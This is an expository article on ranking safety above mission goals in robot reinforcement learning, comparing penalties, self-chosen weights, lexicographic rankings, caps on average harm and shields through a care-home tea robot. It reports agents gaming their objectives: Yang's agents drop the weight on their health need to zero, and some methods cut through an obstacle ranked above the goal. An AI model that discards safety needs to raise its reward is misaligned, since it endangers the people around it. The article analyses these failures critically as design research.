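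In the paper's example, a robot on a shelf has a badly designed reward, which takes away a point per second on the shelf and gives a point per second while the robot falls. Like most learning robots, it discounts the future, so a penalty at the end of a long fall has little effect on its decision at the edge. By the paper's formula, with the settings used for its graphs, the penalty must be at least 4.4 to deter a one-second fall and about 295 to deter a five-second fall. A care-home robot would face the same problem with any harm that comes long after the action that caused it, as might happen if it left a hot cup near the edge of a table.

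Massiani and colleagues also explain that the result does not hold if the designer permits some risk, because the penalty that matches the permitted level leaves the robot indifferent between safe and unsafe actions. In the tea example this happens at a *W* of about 606, where routes A and B tie and the robot might take either. A robot that moves among frail people can rarely bring the risk to zero, so its designer usually has to permit some. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee still holds when a neural network approximates the values, as in most current learning robots.

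Randomness weakens the guarantee too. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied a common kind of learning that pays the robot a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The robot then always has some chance of taking any action, including a harmful one, so no finite penalty makes its policy completely safe. The designer can make the chance of harm as small as they like by raising the penalty, but raising the bonus increases it again. The designer can avoid this after training by having the robot always take its most likely action, which is safe once the penalty passes a finite threshold. The bonus also helps by teaching the robot to keep its distance from places where few safe actions remain.

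### What a huge penalty does to learning

Suppose the designer of the tea robot sets *W* at 270,000. On route B, 9,999 trips in 10,000 earn 21 points, and the remaining one loses almost 270,000. The robot has a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 trips without a scald, which would make route B look free of risk. To estimate the average loss to within about a point, the robot would need around 7 million trips. A simulator can supply that many, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on how accurately it simulates the rare scalds.

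When harm is common early in training, a heavy penalty can teach a robot to avoid the task altogether. Knox and colleagues point out that a car that drives badly may correctly learn not to drive, and then never improve. They suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the driving gets better. *Trajectory First* (2025) reports a similar failure with a simulated robot that had to press a button. When the researchers sharply raised the collision penalties, one existing learning method produced policies that never touched the button. A method that first searched for promising movements still solved the task.

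The size of a penalty may matter less than what it penalises. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars whose size and exact position it could not sense. A collision penalty is zero until contact, and each step is also penalised, so the path with the lowest total penalty passes as close to the pillar as possible without touching it. The arm learned to leave a gap of only 9.6 millimetres. When Hao tested it with thicker pillars, its rate of safe success fell below 10%.

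Raising the collision penalty 25 to 50 times produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. Adding a penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar worked better. The gap grew to 47.9 millimetres and safe success stayed above 88%, although the path became about 19% longer. This supports basing a safety drive on predicted harm instead of on injuries. A tea robot penalised for bringing a hot cup close to someone gets useful feedback on nearly every trip, long before any injury occurs.

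### A robot that chooses its own weights

In all of these designs, a person sets the weights, but in Yang's later work the robot sets them. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023) keeps the gates of the five-level hierarchy but also lists *innate-values-driven reinforcement learning*, which the survey classes as a needs hierarchy combined with a neural network. The reward in this newer method has no gates.

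Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, defines the reward at each step as

*R* = *n*₁*u*₁ + *n*₂*u*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*u*ₖ,

where *u*ᵢ is the utility that an action brings to need *i*, and *n*ᵢ is the weight of that need. So far this is an ordinary weighted sum. The new step is that the agent selects the weights together with the action, and learns whichever combination brings the most reward over time.

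To see what this does to a ranking, suppose the tea robot has only two needs, with weights that add up to 1, and its routes have these invented utilities:

| Route | Safety utility | Delivery utility | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, the robot takes route B. If it can choose the weights, it gets the highest possible score, 0.9, by putting all the weight on delivery and taking route A. Route A's low safety utility then has no effect on the score. With other numbers, all the weight could go to safety, but the ranking would then depend on which utility is largest, not on the designer's decision. Safety needs are especially vulnerable because they mostly appear as losses, which an agent can cancel by giving them a weight of zero.

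Something like this happened in Yang's experiments, which used VIZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game *Doom*. In three of the four scenarios, the agents had to survive against monsters or other enemies. In the fourth, they had to get down a guarded corridor to a green vest. Yang defined four utilities: health, ammunition, the game's own rewards and the number of enemies killed. Each started with a weight of 0.25, which stayed fixed for the standard algorithms used as benchmarks.

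The agents that chose their own weights generally scored higher than the benchmarks. In the three survival scenarios, IV-A2C, the version that performed better in most tests, reduced the weights of health, ammunition and the game's rewards to about zero and raised the weight of kills to about one. In the corridor, the weight of reaching the vest settled at around 0.6 and the weight of kills at around 0.4. Yang compares the IV-A2C agent to a brave and fearless hero in battle. A second version, IV-DQN, kept its weights close together in two of the survival scenarios.

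This is a sensible way to play *Doom*, where a player stays alive by killing monsters. But health was one of the agent's safety needs, which are at the bottom of the hierarchy and are supposed to come first, and training removed it from the reward. The tests included no need that the agent had to rank first, no bystander it could hurt and no user pressing it to hurry. They therefore show that flexible weights can improve performance in a game, but not that an agent would keep a safety need its designer cared about. Yang leaves real-world robots and their interaction with people to future work.

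*Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Multi-Agent Cognitive Modeling* (Yang, 2024) applies the same weighted reward to teams and tests it on battles in the strategy game *StarCraft*. The team version won more often than the methods Yang compared it with, clearly in one battle and only slightly in another. Yang found that its performance was sensitive to how the designer defined the utilities, which is another reason to keep a safety need out of the weighted reward. A designer could keep the original safety gate and let the robot choose weights only for the needs below it, which would preserve most of the flexibility.

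### What weights are good for

Weighted sums are popular for good reasons. As Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, they fit standard training software, add little computation to each training step and suit objectives that are preferences rather than firm requirements. Including a safety penalty can also make robots much safer. *ContactRL* (2025) describes a robot that deliberately touches people. When it was rewarded only for reaching the target, it exceeded the force limit of 50 newtons in 52% of trials. A penalty for excessive force cut this to 13%, and further terms for jerky movement and the final approach cut it to 0.2%. Too much weight on safety made the robot overly cautious. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a four-legged robot rewarded only for speed tilted by more than 30° and had an estimated 85% chance of exceeding its limits, while a fixed penalty kept it within those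 limits throughout learning.

Weights can solve the tea problem. At the original penalty for delay, any *W* between about 606 and 210,000 makes the robot take route B. If the designer also caps the penalty at 0.1 points per second, a *W* of 10,000 gives route B at every permitted level of urgency. Knox and colleagues defend such trade-offs. They argue that with the right weights, saving fuel would have almost no effect on how often a car crashes, and they propose money as a common unit for the weights. Their argument is sound within limits, but *W* = 10,000 is a safe choice here only because the table lists every route and its exact risk. A designer doesn't have that information for a building the robot hasn't seen.

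Weights are better suited to lesser needs, where the designer usually wants a compromise. A robot that strictly ranked a full battery above deliveries would head for the charger at 99%. With weights, it can deliver tea at 40% and recharge at 15%. If the designer gets the weights slightly wrong, someone waits a few minutes longer for a drink.

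## Ranking objectives strictly

A strict ranking, or *lexicographic order*, works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Suppose every option has a list of scores, starting with the most important objective. Option *u* ranks above option *v* if

*u*ₖ > *v*ₖ at the first position *k* where the two lists differ.

Later entries have no effect, so no amount of mission value makes up for a loss of safety.

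For the robot with the cup of tea, the first entry is the chance of avoiding a scald and the second is the mission score. Route A has the list (99%, 27), route B has (99.99%, 21) and waiting has (100%, 0). Waiting has the highest first entry, so the robot never delivers the tea, and it would still wait even if a route had only a one-in-a-billion risk of a scald.

### Slack

Most practical versions of the ranking allow some *slack*, the loss on a higher objective that the designer will accept to do better on lower ones. The robot finds the lowest available risk, keeps every option whose risk is within the slack of that minimum, and chooses among them by mission score. The table below includes route C, which has a 0.4% risk and scores 23.

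| Slack (percentage points) | Options that remain | The robot takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait | nothing, it waits |
| 0.1 | wait, B | B |
| 0.5 | wait, B, C | C |
| 1 | wait, B, C, A | A |

A slack of 0.1 points is enough for the robot to bring the resident the tea by route B. With a slack of 0.5 points, the robot takes route C, which it would not choose under a weighted sum, whatever the penalty.

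Slack can make a robot's choice depend on options it doesn't use, because slack is measured from the safest option available. Take three routes with risks of 0%, 0.08% and 0.16%, where the riskier routes are faster. With a slack of 0.1 percentage points, the robot takes the 0.08% route, since the 0.16% route is too far from the safest one. If a cleaner then closes the 0% route, the lowest available risk rises to 0.08% and the 0.16% route comes within the slack, so the robot switches to it and doubles its risk.

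A fixed limit avoids this, but it gives the robot no way to choose when every option breaks the limit, as might happen if a resident stumbles towards a robot holding a hot cup. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) handles both cases. Each ranked rule has a measure of risk *q* and an acceptable threshold γ, and the ranking applies to the excess risk, max(0, *q* − γ). All policies that meet the threshold tie at zero, so the next rule decides between them. If no policy meets it, the robot minimises the excess. This is probably the easiest version for a care home to defend, because the manager can state the threshold in advance and check afterwards whether the robot met it.

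### What the ranking gives up

Expected utility theory gives a precise account of how a strict ranking differs from a weighted sum. As Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a single number can represent an agent's preferences between gambles, through its expected value, exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms:

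- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it likes *p* at least as much as *q*, and *q* at least as much as *r*, it likes *p* at least as much as *r*.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if *q* lies between *p* and *r* in its preferences, some mixture α*p* + (1 − α)*r* is exactly as good as *q*.

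A strict ranking satisfies the first three axioms but violates continuity. Let *p* be tea after 60 seconds, *q* tea after 180 seconds and *r* a scald. A robot with a scald penalty of 1,000 points is indifferent between slow tea and fast tea with a 0.6% chance of a scald, because the fast tea's 27 points minus an expected penalty of 6 equals the slow tea's 21. A robot that ranks safety strictly is never indifferent between the two. It prefers the fast tea if the chance of a scald is zero and the slow tea otherwise.

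Shakerinava and colleagues draw on a theorem by Hausner (1954), who dropped continuity and kept the other three axioms. The agent's preferences then correspond to a list of utilities, compared lexicographically. This is a useful defence of strict rankings, because a robot that refuses every trade-off between objectives may be impractical, but its preferences are consistent and never form a cycle.

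The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard argument that a single number cannot always represent a strict ranking of objectives. Suppose risk can take any value between 0 and 1, and every combination of risk and mission score is assigned a number. At each level of risk, a successful delivery must get a higher number than a failed one, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different levels of risk cannot overlap, because any option with a lower risk must outrank every option with a higher one. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. This is impossible because the values between 0 and 1, unlike the fractions, cannot be listed one by one.

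The argument requires a continuous range of risks. With only a few routes, a large enough penalty still reproduces the ranking, as in the tea example.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's result to agents that make a series of decisions. They add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of one particular outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. The utility then has two entries, one for the probability of staying safe and one for everything else. In their example, an agent has four steps to cross a small grid, and leaving certain squares carries a 10% chance of disaster. From a green square, the agent goes left because it is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. From a red square, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward. The reward decides the second choice only because the two directions tie exactly on safety, which is easy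 to arrange on a grid but rare for a robot in a real corridor.

They also prove that an agent with strictly ranked objectives never needs to choose at random, whereas a robot that maximises its mission score under a limit on average risk may need to. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at every level, which their own two-entry model does not do for safety. With a limit of 0.5% per trip, the tea robot would do best by taking route A on 49.5% of trips and route B on the rest. Its average risk would be 0.5% and its average score 23.97, compared with 23 for route C. But the residents would face a 1% risk on almost half the trips, which the care home presumably did not intend. Allowing slack on the average risk has the same effect, so the designer should apply the slack to each route separately.

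Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict rankings suit only objectives that nobody should trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

### How robots plan and learn with a ranking

A robot that can predict the results of its actions can apply the ranking one level at a time. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes the common procedure. The planner optimises the top objective alone, adds a constraint that forbids any worse result on it, and then optimises the next objective.

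A learning robot has to estimate the risks from experience. Many such robots learn a *Q-value* for each action in each situation, a prediction of the total future reward after taking that action. With ranked objectives, the robot learns separate Q-values for each objective, so the reward for delivering tea is not included in the safety estimate.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári studied strict ranking with no slack in 1998. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) gave each objective its own slack in a planning algorithm and proved that the algorithm converges with this slack. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed two families of learning algorithms that later work uses as baselines.

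Their value-based algorithm takes in one reward signal per objective and a tolerance τ, which serves as the slack. At each step, it keeps the actions whose safety Q-value is within τ of the best, filters the remaining actions by the next objective, and picks at random from whatever is left. Now and then it tries a random action instead, so that it keeps exploring. It then updates the Q-value of objective *i* for the action *a* it took in situation *s*:

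*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + α [*R*ᵢ + γ max *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *R*ᵢ is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, α is the learning rate and γ discounts the future. In ordinary Q-learning the maximum covers every action *a*′. In this version it covers only the actions that pass the filters for higher objectives. The algorithm returns the finished Q-values, which become a policy when the robot applies the same filters to them.

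Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to the right policy if there are finitely many situations and actions, the robot keeps trying every action in every situation, and τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the Q-values of any two actions. They note that nobody can generally know this difference in advance. Presumably they mean the smallest nonzero difference, because the condition would otherwise rule out exact ties, which are the only cases in which a strict ranking lets the mission affect the robot's choice.

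For a larger τ, they prove a weaker guarantee, that the long-run loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). The loss can exceed τ because the robot can use up the tolerance again at every step. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 times the tolerance. A tea robot that tolerates an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk per action could therefore accept up to 10 extra points over a whole trip. To keep the total within 0.1 points, the designer would have to set the tolerance at 0.001 points per action.

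The other family trains a single neural network to choose actions directly. It uses the same reward signals and improves the network on the top objective first. It then improves the next objective, more slowly, while keeping the top one within a small tolerance of the level it reached. A multiplier enforces this limit by rising whenever safety falls too low. The network is therefore always learning from a weighted sum, but the algorithm keeps changing the weights to protect the ranking instead of relying on a designer to guess them once.

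*Prioritised soft Q-decomposition*, by Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, handles continuous actions, such as the exact speed of a wheel. It takes in a ranked list of subtasks, each with a slack, and learns the top one without restriction. The actions within the slack of the best form what Rietz and colleagues call the *indifference space*, and the robot learns the next subtask using only those actions. The result is a score for every action:

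*Q*(*s*, *a*) = ln *c*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + ln *c*ₙ₋₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*),

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if subtask *i* permits the action and 0 if it does not. Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 is minus infinity, permitted actions keep their score on the lowest subtask and forbidden actions can never be chosen for any reward.

This single score for ranked objectives is consistent with Debreu because minus infinity is not an ordinary number and all actions within the slack count as equally safe. A designer could not have written the score down beforehand, since the robot has to learn which actions are safe before it can work out any *c*ᵢ. The safety part is separate and reusable, so a care home could keep the learned rule about scalding and train the robot on a new delivery task ranked below it.

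### The first safety tests

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three existing methods for learning under constraints, running each method ten times in three simulated environments. They set their own algorithms to minimise a safety cost first and maximise reward second.

In the first environment, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region. All the ranked algorithms learned fairly safe behaviour, and the value-based one earned about as much reward as standard algorithms that ignored safety. In the second, the agent had to cross a large grid with unsafe squares, with a 10% chance at each step of being pushed in a random direction. The value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. The two ranked algorithms that trained a network directly were about as safe as the better of the constrained methods and earned the most reward.

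The third environment was a busy road junction, with a reward of 10 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, yet still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent makes progress on the second objective when the first is too hard. This is the wrong way to fail for a safety need, though it may be reasonable in a game. A robot that cannot learn to avoid people should not go on to learn to deliver tea faster. A designer would need a separate rule that stops the robot when the top level stays unmet, such as the gate in a behaviour tree.

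Skalse and colleagues also point out that their algorithms guarantee a safe policy only at the end of training and do not keep the robot safe while it learns.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods keep the ranking more reliably, though most of the evidence still comes from simulation. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes a gradient *g*ᵢ for each objective, which is the direction to adjust the network to improve that objective. It then looks for an update *d* that satisfies *g*ᵢ · *d* ≥ 0 for every higher objective and is otherwise as close as possible to the gradient of the lowest one. To a first approximation, such an update never makes a higher objective worse.

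They tested this with an agent whose priorities were, in order, to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it. LPA is a 2024 method by Tercan and Prabhu that also projects gradients, and LPPO is one of the algorithms from Skalse and colleagues. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, and higher returns are better. An obstacle return of 0 means no collisions.

| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
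|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG without equal practice | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 |

The older methods scored higher on the goal by cutting through the obstacle, even though avoiding the obstacle ranked above reaching the goal. The full version of LPPG avoided the obstacle but scored much lower on the goal. With "equal practice", the algorithm picks a random number of levels from the top of the ranking for each update, so that every level gets trained. Without it, the agent collected most of its experience near the low-priority goal, and its estimates for the other objectives were too poor to protect them. In a test with two goals, the version without equal practice scored 199 on the more important goal and 604 on the less important one.

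Judged by its own strict ranking of objectives, LPPG would come last of the four methods in the table, because it scored 98 on staying on the map, the first objective, and the others scored 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to leftover randomness from exploration. They are probably right, but a strict ranking would still count it. Something similar happened when they trained a simulated humanoid with staying upright as the first priority, walking forward as the second and saving energy as the third. Their method walked much better than an ordinary weighted sum (108 against 62) but scored slightly lower on staying upright (543 against 571).

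Robots that work near people cannot be allowed to scald someone while learning, so learning from recorded data would help. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a policy on such data, first to minimise a safety cost and then to earn reward while keeping the cost within a budget. They tested it on 12 simulated tasks and scaled the costs so that any value below 1 was within budget. (The Yang here is Hsin-Jung Yang, not the Qin Yang who designed the five-level hierarchy.)

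LexiSafe stayed within the cost budget on all 12 tasks and earned the highest average reward in both groups of tasks. Two of the other methods, FISOR and LSPC-O, also stayed within budget on all 12. FISOR had a lower cost than LexiSafe on every task, and LSPC-O had a lower cost on 11. If safety strictly came first, FISOR would beat LexiSafe on every task, despite earning much less reward. LexiSafe is better described as a method that keeps cost within a limit and uses the ranking in training to do so.

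Yang and colleagues also tried a weighted sum on a driving task, with crash weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. None of these weights produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the weight did not reliably reduce crashes. LexiSafe met its limits on both crashes and speed, whichever the researchers ranked first. However, it also adjusts its penalties automatically during training, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the ranking.

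The most informative comparison with weighted sums is in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026), which simulates a delivery robot. The method uses a trained model, without retraining it, to generate 16 possible paths at a time. It adjusts each path to reduce the penalty for crossing lawns, but only in ways that don't increase the penalty for driving over steps the robot cannot climb. It then discards paths one priority level at a time, with a small tolerance at each level. Jia and How simulated 60 trips to front doors, three times per method.

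| Method | Trips completed | Metres on lawn per trip | Trips that failed at a high step | Metres driven per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.3 | 9.24 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Three tuned weighted sums | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Strict ranking | 56.0 | 2.60 | 2.0 | 36.9 |

The ranking did better on both objectives and on deliveries, but the robot drove about 9 metres further per trip. Jia and How explain that a long trip can build up a much larger lawn penalty than a short one, so a weight that keeps the objectives in the right order on one trip may fail on the next. On a robot arm, whose movements are short and similar in size, a well-tuned weighted sum did as well as the ranking. In a further test with fixed obstacles, the two methods again did equally well at their best settings, but the weighted sum needed a weight close to 1, while the ranking worked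 with settings anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000.

This suggests that a strict ranking is most useful when the designer can't predict how large the mission's rewards will be, as with a robot that takes requests from users. However, the top objective in the delivery test was staying on ground the robot could physically drive over, and nobody was walking on the pavement. The method also plans only a short way ahead, so on three trips it led the robot into an area that was fine at the time but had no way back onto the pavement.

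### Where the ranking breaks down

If a robot ranks safety strictly above its mission, with no slack, the mission almost never affects its choices, because it matters only when two actions are exactly equally safe. A robot can nearly always lower its risk a little by slowing down, so if it minimizes risk before considering anything else, it will slow down until it stops.

Errors in the estimates make this worse. Suppose two routes both have a true risk of 0.01%, and the robot simulates 100,000 trips on each. It should see about 10 scalds per route, but counts of 7 and 13 would be unremarkable. Without slack, the robot takes the route with 7, even if it is ten times longer and the difference in counts is pure chance. The slack therefore has to be larger than the typical error. A slack of 0.1 percentage points is ample here. With a slack of 0.001 points, the robot would need about 2 million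 trips per route to reduce the typical error in the comparison to even 0.001 points.

Wongpiromsarn handles these errors more carefully, with an algorithm that divides the possible policies into regions, tests some policies in each, and discards regions that provably cannot contain the best one. Policies it cannot yet tell apart move on to the next level. The algorithm can stop at any time, and it returns a policy with a proven bound, at each level, on how much better the robot could have done. The designer has to supply a limit on how quickly risk can change between similar policies. This is hard to do in a building full of people, but a bound that depends on a stated assumption is still better than an unknown error.

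Slack also allows, up to a limit, the trade that the ranking was meant to forbid. Within the slack, the robot accepts extra risk for any gain, however small, as it would below the limit of a safety gate. With 0.1 points of slack and 20 deliveries a day, that could mean an extra scald every 50 days on average. With a weighted sum, the robot would accept the extra risk only for a reasonable gain. The designer could use slack to rule out dangerous routes, then choose among the rest with a weighted sum that still includes safety. In the tea example, a slack of 0.1 points and a scald penalty of 1,000 give route B at every level of urgency, as long as the delivery is worth more than waiting, because routes A and C are already ruled out.

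Finally, learning can settle on the wrong policy even when the designer has chosen the slack well. Yang and colleagues note that Tercan and Prabhu showed in 2024 that Q-learning with ranked thresholds has flaws of this kind. One such error is the *illusion of control*. If the robot estimates the risk of entering a narrow corridor by assuming that safety alone will decide its later actions, the corridor looks safe, because the robot could always move at walking-frame pace. Once the robot is inside, the mission also affects its speed, and it goes as fast as the slack allows. To avoid this, Rietz and colleagues estimate the value of each objective under the policy the robot will actually follow, with all its objectives included.

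## Safety limits outside the objective

A designer can also take safety out of the quantity that the robot maximises and impose it as a constraint. An urgent mission then can't outweigh a violation, however much reward it offers. Some constraints apply only to the robot's average behaviour, so it could still endanger the resident in the corridor on a particular occasion. Others apply to every movement it makes.

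### A cap on average harm

The usual way to state a learning task with a limit is a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible situations, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost at each step and a cap *b* on the total. The robot has to find the policy π that

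maximises *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *b*,

where *R* is the expected total reward and *C* the expected total cost. If a scald costs 1 and everything else costs 0, *C* is the chance of a scald per trip, and a limit of 0.5% means *b* = 0.005.

Most training algorithms enforce the cap through a penalty. The robot maximises *R* − λ*C*, just as it would under a weighted sum, but the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ after every round of practice:

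λ ← max(0, λ + η(*Ĉ* − *b*)),

where *Ĉ* is the cost measured in that round and η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the robot exceeds the cap and falls while it stays below. The designer chooses a limit that people can understand, and the algorithm searches for the weight.

In the tea example, routes A and B tie at a penalty of about 606 points per scald. If λ starts at 0 and η is 20,000, each round on route A raises λ by 100 and each round on route B lowers it by 98. The robot takes route A for seven rounds, until λ reaches 700. After that it mostly alternates between the two routes, λ moves between roughly 500 and 700, and the average risk settles at 0.5%.

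This assumes that the robot responds to a new penalty at once. A neural network takes time to change its behaviour, and the delay makes the multiplier overshoot. If the choice of route reflects the value of λ three rounds earlier, the robot takes route A for ten rounds while λ climbs to 1,000. It then takes route B for eight rounds while λ falls to 216, goes back to route A, and the swings continue. If training stopped during a stretch on route A, the finished robot would scald residents at twice the permitted rate. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists this oscillation and sensitivity to settings such as η among the method's well-known weaknesses.

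The cap does not protect anyone during training either, because the penalty rises only after the robot exceeds the cap. *SafeDojo* (2026) also identifies unsafe exploration as a problem with methods that learn from direct trial and error. It instead trains the robot inside a learned video model, which predicts what the cameras would show after each action and the resulting safety costs.

Even a multiplier that settles perfectly controls only an average. In the example from the discussion of strict rankings, the best policy under a 0.5% cap takes route A on 49.5% of trips. The robot uses up the whole allowance because it gains nothing by staying below the cap. Over 10,000 deliveries, it would scald about 50 people, compared with one for a robot that always took route B, and its deliveries would arrive a minute sooner on average.

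The cap also does not control who bears the risk. If the east and west wings order about the same amount of tea, the robot could meet the cap by taking route A on every trip to the east wing and route B on every trip to the west wing. Residents of the east wing would then face a 1% risk on each trip. The designer could set a separate cap for each wing or each trip, but has to think of this beforehand.

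A cap suits harms that a designer can count and will tolerate at some rate, such as bumping into furniture. It can also cover some ethical constraints, such as not entering a bedroom without knocking, if the robot can detect each violation. It doesn't suit a harm that should never happen, because a cap of zero on scalds, for example, would leave the tea robot waiting again.

### Caps in robot foundation models

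Many general-purpose robots now run on *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction in words and produce movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model under a cap on safety violations. A simulated robot with wheels and an arm had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn, in homes drawn from 150,000 computer-generated scenes.

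The researchers chose scenes that would provoke mistakes. The robot could get stuck in a narrow corner, hit something it had seen earlier but could no longer see, damage fragile things beside its target, knock a precariously placed knife off a table, or touch a hot stove. Getting stuck in a corner or touching a stove added 1 to the cost at each step it lasted, while each other violation added 1 once, at its final step. The researchers capped the cost at 20% of the level where it had settled under FLaRe, an earlier training method that rewards only task success.

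| Training method | Finding an object | Picking it up | Fetching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only (FLaRe) | 82.2% success, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a safety penalty in the reward | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

The model trained under a cap had a total cost 84% lower than FLaRe's and succeeded slightly more often. In a separate comparison, the adjustable multiplier produced more successes than any fixed penalty that kept the cost within the same limit, which is good evidence that learning the weight works better than fixing it in advance.

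The cap is less convincing as a safety requirement. It was based on how badly an earlier robot behaved rather than on what people would accept around them, and a cost of 8 for every object fetched would not be acceptable in a care home. The average cost also stayed within the cap only under familiar conditions. For finding objects, the cap was about 2.3, but the average cost rose to between 2.5 and 3.2 when Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials in the scenes. The choice of training scenes mattered just as much. A model trained in single rooms without the planted hazards had a cost of 5.0 and succeeded only 64.5% of the time.

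Zhang and colleagues also gave the models unfamiliar instructions, which the models almost never completed. FLaRe's average safety cost was 71.7, largely because its robot kept colliding with things, while SafeVLA's was 2.2. SafeVLA's robot tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop, which is how a safety need should work when a mission fails. The researchers also ran the trained policy on a physical two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they reported no failure rates.

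Tayal and Nambi's ShieldVLA replaces the running total of costs with an estimate of the worst moment ahead. If ℓ(*s*) is the safety margin in situation *s*, positive when safe and negative during a violation, the model learns to approximate

*V*(*s*) = max over policies of the smallest future ℓ.

The full formula also discounts later moments. A positive *V* means that some way of continuing stays safe throughout. Because *V* uses the minimum margin rather than the total, many harmless seconds can't offset one terrible one. When the model predicts that an action leaves a safe way to continue, training rewards only task progress. Otherwise, training ignores the task and pushes the robot towards safer actions. A separate vision-language model supplies the margins by rating each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre.

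Tayal and Nambi counted a run as a success only if the robot finished without any violations, which is a more useful measure for a safety need. On the fetching task, SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of runs and ShieldVLA in 49%, while the average cost fell from 9.0 to 5.5. For a robot arm reaching past a small cylinder, success rose from 34% to 45% and the cost fell from 13.4 to 3.5. Even the better method failed or broke a safety rule in more than half of these runs. All tests were in simulation.

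A cruder safety signal, which indicated only whether the robot had collided, lowered the arm's safety cost further, to 1.2, but also lowered its success rate to 25%. A designer who ranked safety above task success would have to prefer that version. Despite its name, ShieldVLA has no shield while the robot is working, so its safety, like SafeVLA's, depends on what the network has learned.

### Shields

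A *shield* is a safety filter that checks every action against a formal model of the robot and its surroundings. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) introduced the method to robot learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The designer writes a rule, such as "the tank never overflows", in a precise logical language and supplies a simplified model of what can happen after each action. An algorithm treats the task as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move for the robot, and finds every situation from which the robot can still keep the rule for ever. The shield permits only actions that keep the robot within those situations.

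Suppose the care home's corridor consists of one-metre squares, and the robot and a resident can each move one square per second in either direction. The rule is that at least one empty square must separate them. Since the resident might walk towards the robot at any time, the shield works as follows:

| Empty squares between them | What the robot may do |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | move forward, wait or back away |
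| 2 | wait or back away |
| 1 | back away |

An ordinary distance sensor could enforce this table. The shield is more useful in a dead end, where a resident who kept walking would eventually trap the robot against the wall. Because the algorithm looks ahead, it lets the robot enter only if the robot could get out before the resident reached the entrance.

A shield can either give the learning robot a list of permitted actions or let it choose freely and replace any action that breaks the rule. Both designs protect from the first training step, which a cap on average harm cannot do. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that in the replacement design, the robot learns to stop proposing dangerous actions if it is penalized for proposing them. If it gets only the reward for the replacement, it may keep proposing them indefinitely, so it is safe only while the shield stays on.

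The guarantee is strong, but it holds only if the model is correct. If a resident on a mobility scooter can cover two squares per second, the table above is wrong and the shield will permit a collision. If the designer assumes the worst about everyone, no action may ever count as safe, and the robot cannot deliver tea to a room at the end of a corridor. Assuming that residents always stop before they touch a robot allows more deliveries, but the guarantee then depends on even confused residents stopping.

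Models also grow quickly. A corridor of 20 squares with one robot and five residents has 20⁶, or 64 million, possible arrangements. Chance is a separate problem, because a strict shield treats a 1 in 10,000 risk of a scald as a possible violation and blocks route B. Designers can allow actions whose estimated risk stays under a threshold, but the robot can then take the maximum allowed risk at every step, as it could with slack.

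### Braking for a resident

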